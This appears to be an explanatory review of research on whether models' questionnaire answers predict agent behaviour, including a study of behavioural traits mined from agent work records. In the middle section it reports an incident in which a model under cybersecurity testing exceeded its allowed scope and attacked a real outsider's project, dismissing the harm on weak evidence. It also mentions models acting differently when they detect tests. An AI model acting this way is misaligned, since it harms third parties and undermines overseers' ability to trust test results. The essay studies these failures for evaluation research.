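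Differences between a test and an agent's work don't by themselves show that the test result won't carry over. A driving test differs from a commute in many ways but still gives some indication of how a person drives. The argument needs evidence that the differences change the behaviour in question, and the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young offer is uneven.

Some of the evidence concerns ability. A model with access to tools answered 27.3% of questions involving dates correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. A simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Scaffolds change what a model can do, but these results are weak evidence that they also change its traits, because a model can solve more puzzles without becoming more reckless or less honest.

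Their point about wording is better. Models often change their answers when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. If two descriptions of the same situation get different answers about what the model would do, at least one answer is wrong.

The most relevant studies compare chatbots with agents built on the same models. The chatbots usually refused harmful requests, but the agents often carried them out, even when nobody had used a trick to get round their training. In another study, developers applied standard safety training to a model that had learned to behave badly, and it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results show that putting a model in an agent scaffold can change how it behaves. They don't quite test whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour, because refusing a request in a chat is itself behaviour.

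People's answers to hypothetical questions have similar problems. In one cited study, answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict what people did in a real one. In another, answers and behaviour differed more when the description contained less context. If the same is true of models, a fuller description would bring their answers closer to their behaviour. A researcher could test this by adding the lunch plans and the fire safety policy to the question.

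Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also ask why a model's answers should match an agent's actions. The model might react to a description just as it would to the real situation, but this is doubtful because models can often tell tests from real use and sometimes behave differently when they do. Alternatively, the model might forecast its own behaviour. It would then have to know how it would act and report this honestly. Its original training text was written before the model existed, so it can't contain examples of the model's own conduct. A short description also fits many situations, and the agent might behave well in some and badly in others.

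The authors grant that models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training, as Betley and colleagues' models did. They expect an agent's behavior to be much harder to forecast, but they call their evidence preliminary and say that whether answers carry over to agents is still an open empirical question. They want the people who use questionnaires as safety tests to prove that the answers do carry over. That seems fair, given how seldom self-reports have predicted behavior even on short tasks.

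### Uses of questionnaires that survive

The objection applies only to inferences about behaviour. Researchers can use a questionnaire to test whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, and they don't need to assume anything about what an agent would do. A questionnaire can also test for a narrow risk in a chatbot, such as giving dangerous medical advice in reply to a written question, because the reply is itself the behaviour of concern.

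A questionnaire could also prove useful for testing agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest trying a safety test on *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to have a known bad tendency. If the test doesn't pick out these models, it isn't measuring the tendency, but if it picks them out reliably, with several scaffolds and in varied situations, it has at least some construct validity.

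The choice of model organisms matters. Lulla and colleagues trained models on questionnaire items, so another questionnaire would be almost bound to pick those models out. Models that acquired a tendency from examples of conduct, such as insecure code, are a harder and fairer test. Even then, a questionnaire that catches a crudely trained model may miss a subtler tendency, or a model that hides its tendency when it detects a test. The authors therefore also recommend trying the test on ordinary models whose behaviour is already known.

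### Whether a simple game has the same problem

A goal-directed test avoids part of the objection, because the model acts, gets feedback and can revise its plan. But a company will use a different scaffold from the game's, and the game is only one situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young prefer tests that run agents in realistic settings, but say even the better existing ones lack demonstrated construct validity.

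They compare the problem with testing a car. A few test drives show a lot about a car's safety because the car will behave in much the same way on other roads. An agent has far more possible actions, so nobody can assume the same about it. Safety also depends heavily on rare acts, so a model that behaves well in 99 situations may still be unsafe because of what it does in the hundredth.

Researchers who use simple games sometimes limit their conclusions for this reason. Okcu and colleagues, for example, present their grid experiments only as evidence about the mechanisms they studied. Even a small change to a game can matter. In hidden persuasion games, o3 won 6% against a program but 51% against people playing a role, so its score in one version poorly predicted its score in the other.

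An observed weakness may carry over better than a score. A company can't tell much from o3's 6% score about how often a sales agent would succeed, but it can check the agent's real conversations for the cause of many of o3's losses, which was disclosing facts before asking questions. A failure in a game also proves that the model can fail in that way, while a success proves less because the game may leave out whatever would cause trouble at work.

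A researcher can find out how far a test result carries over to a job by making the test more like the job one step at a time. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps to its budget in a short game with a list of allowed moves. The researcher could place the same decision among other messages in a realistic inbox, then replace the list with the company's purchasing tools, then extend the game from one decision to 20 weeks of orders, and finally add the company's own scaffold and memory. If the agent starts overspending when the other messages are added, it may be failing to notice the limit. If it starts after several weeks of orders, the cause is more likely to be accumulated pressure or its own earlier mistakes.

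### Calling an act harmful and then doing it

An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to compare answers with actions in a realistic task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

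Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that case in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked it about the situation. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, each indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs where it was allowed to carry on with all 16 statements in the summary.

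The model had the same summary in both conditions, so this is a closer comparison than a questionnaire allows, and missing context can't explain the gap between the model's answers and its actions. But the researchers asked the model about the act and its effects, not whether it would do it. The results show that the model's moral judgement did not determine its behaviour, but they don't show whether it could have predicted that behaviour.

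One likely reason is that the question itself draws the model's attention to the harm. Among the models that attacked, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of harmful runs, depending on the model. The tidy scenarios that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise also make the moral issue explicit. Similarly, the reminders in *SimpleToM* raised models' scores by pointing out which fact mattered.

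That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes considered the harm and then dismissed it. It often concluded, on weak evidence such as signs that the person used AI coding tools, that the target was part of the simulation. It did so more often the longer it worked, so the answer a researcher gets depends partly on when they ask. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect than the facts about the target. With that instruction in the summary, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs, though that is still a lot when attacks are directly prohibited.

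Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completing tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions. They also suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test either idea because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 needed several of the added statements before it usually said that an attack would cause harm. The other six models consistently said this, so their answers did not distinguish Opus 5.5 from the other five. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* had the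 same problem with agents that all promised to follow a policy.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). The experiments cover only cybersecurity, where models may expect their targets to be simulated. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern elsewhere, in which models agree with moral frameworks on written dilemmas but behave destructively when acting as agents with conflicting goals.

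### Finding traits in records of work

Researchers can avoid questionnaires and invented games by studying what agents have already done. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents working on tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They removed unsuitable records and sampled the rest, which left 27,803 records covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. The records come from publicly released benchmark runs, so the agents were still taking tests, although the researchers call the records real-world.

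The researchers turned each record into 318 measurements. For 211 of them, an AI model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or carrying out an action. Software then calculated figures from these labels, such as how often planning followed an evaluation. The other 107 came from a program that analyses word use, for example by counting polite words and first-person pronouns.

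An agent may plan a lot because of its job or its scaffold and not because of the model. To separate these influences, Zhao and colleagues fitted an equation to each measurement:

measurement = overall level + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + remainder.

They then subtracted the task and scaffold effects. Suppose, for example, that planning makes up 38% of the labels in a record, programming tasks typically add 5 percentage points, and this scaffold adds 10. The adjusted figure is 23%, before the researchers add the same constant back to every record. The equation has to include the model effect because some scaffolds are used mostly with one model, and that model's tendencies would otherwise be counted as effects of the scaffold.

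Each measurement then had to pass three filters before it could count as part of a trait:

- **Stability.** The researchers split each model's records for one type of task into random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. They corrected this correlation, r, for the smaller number of records with the formula 2r/(1 + r), and required at least .70. An r of .60 becomes .75 and passes. This left 179 measurements.
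- **Consistency.** Models had to keep roughly the same order from one type of task to another, with an average correlation of at least .30. This left 118.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variation had to lie between models and not between records of the same model. This left 79.

The consistency filter directly tests situation-generalization. It removed 61 of the 179 stable measurements, so about a third of the habits that models showed reliably within one type of task did not carry over well to others. Some measurements passed easily, such as the share of planning, with an average correlation of .52 between types of task, and use of the word "we", with .71. Both are well above the .14 that Newcomb found among boys at a summer camp, but 80 models from rival developers probably differ more from one another than 51 boys do, which raises correlations.

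Even so, only 24% of the remaining variation in planning was between models. Knowing which model an agent uses therefore helps predict how much it will plan on average, but is much less useful for predicting how much it will plan on a single job.

No filter tests the scaffold in the same way. The equation assumes that a scaffold changes every model's behaviour by the same amount. If a scaffold makes one model plan more and another plan less, subtracting the average effect won't remove that difference. To know whether a trait will carry over to a new scaffold, a developer would need to check whether the same models rank in the same order on that trait across scaffolds.

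### Six traits and what their names hide

Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups measurements that rise and fall together, to reduce the 79 measurements to six traits. The table shows what each trait measures and which models scored highest and lowest on it.

| Trait | What a high-scoring agent does | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
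| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Codex |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3.6 27B |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |

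The researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out one of the 12 task types each time. "Planful and deliberate" reappeared almost unchanged in every run, and "absolutist" was the least stable.

The traits had almost no relation to the models' self-reported Big Five scores. Ignoring the sign, the average correlation between a trait and one of these scores was .11. The published significance levels imply that about 65 models had both sets of scores. With that many models, the average correlation would be about .10 by chance even if the scores were unrelated.

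The correlations for individual pairs are less certain. Planful and conscientiousness, the pair with the most obvious connection, correlated at .12, with a 95% interval from about −.13 to .35, so a link as strong as those usually found in people is still possible. Responsible and agreeableness correlated at −.20, the opposite of the expected direction, but "responsible" here means saying "please" and "we", which fits the word only loosely. Some of the low correlations may reflect poor matches between the paired names. The rest may come partly from the questionnaires, since Meyer and colleagues found that most of the differences between models' scores came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale.

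### Style without ability

These records are good evidence about working style. If a developer wants an agent that explains each step to the user, the planful scores are more useful than a questionnaire because they come from agents doing tasks. The language scores may also help explain why users feel that a new model has a different personality, since newer models used much less of the language that counts as responsible (r = −.68 with release date) or energetic (−.53).

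The planful score doesn't measure how well an agent plans. GPT-5.1 got the lowest score, and in one record it planned once at the start and then ran long batches of commands, as a competent engineer might. Developers may also release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which would leave some of its planning out of the record.

The AI's labels are another weakness. A person labelled 56 of the same steps, and agreement with the AI was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .30 overall and .22 for planning. The AI found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. If the AI reacts to phrases such as "next I will", the planful score could be a very stable measure of how often a model uses such phrases rather than how much it plans. The four language traits don't depend on these labels.

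Planful was the only trait that correlated positively with task success (.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps, but newer models are also more planful and are probably more capable for other reasons. The researchers also balanced successful and failed runs in their sample where they could, which obscures differences in success between models. An experiment that changed only how much an agent planned would better test whether planning helps.

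Records are also likely to miss rare acts. The researchers kept at most 30 records for each combination of model, task and scaffold. If an agent did something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a set of 30 records would have a 97% chance of missing it. Records will also show no deception, whatever the agent's tendencies, if it never had an opportunity to deceive anyone.

The same problem arises with theory of mind. An agent that never asks a colleague what she knows may be unable to recognize that she might know something useful, may have that ability but not use it, or may already have the information. The record of a job seldom shows which explanation is right, because nobody controlled who knew what. A researcher could turn the record into a test by restarting two copies of the job from just before the agent wrote to the colleague. In one copy, the agent's workspace would contain evidence that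 she has read the relevant file, and in the other, evidence that she hasn't. An agent that keeps track of what she knows should write a different message in each copy.
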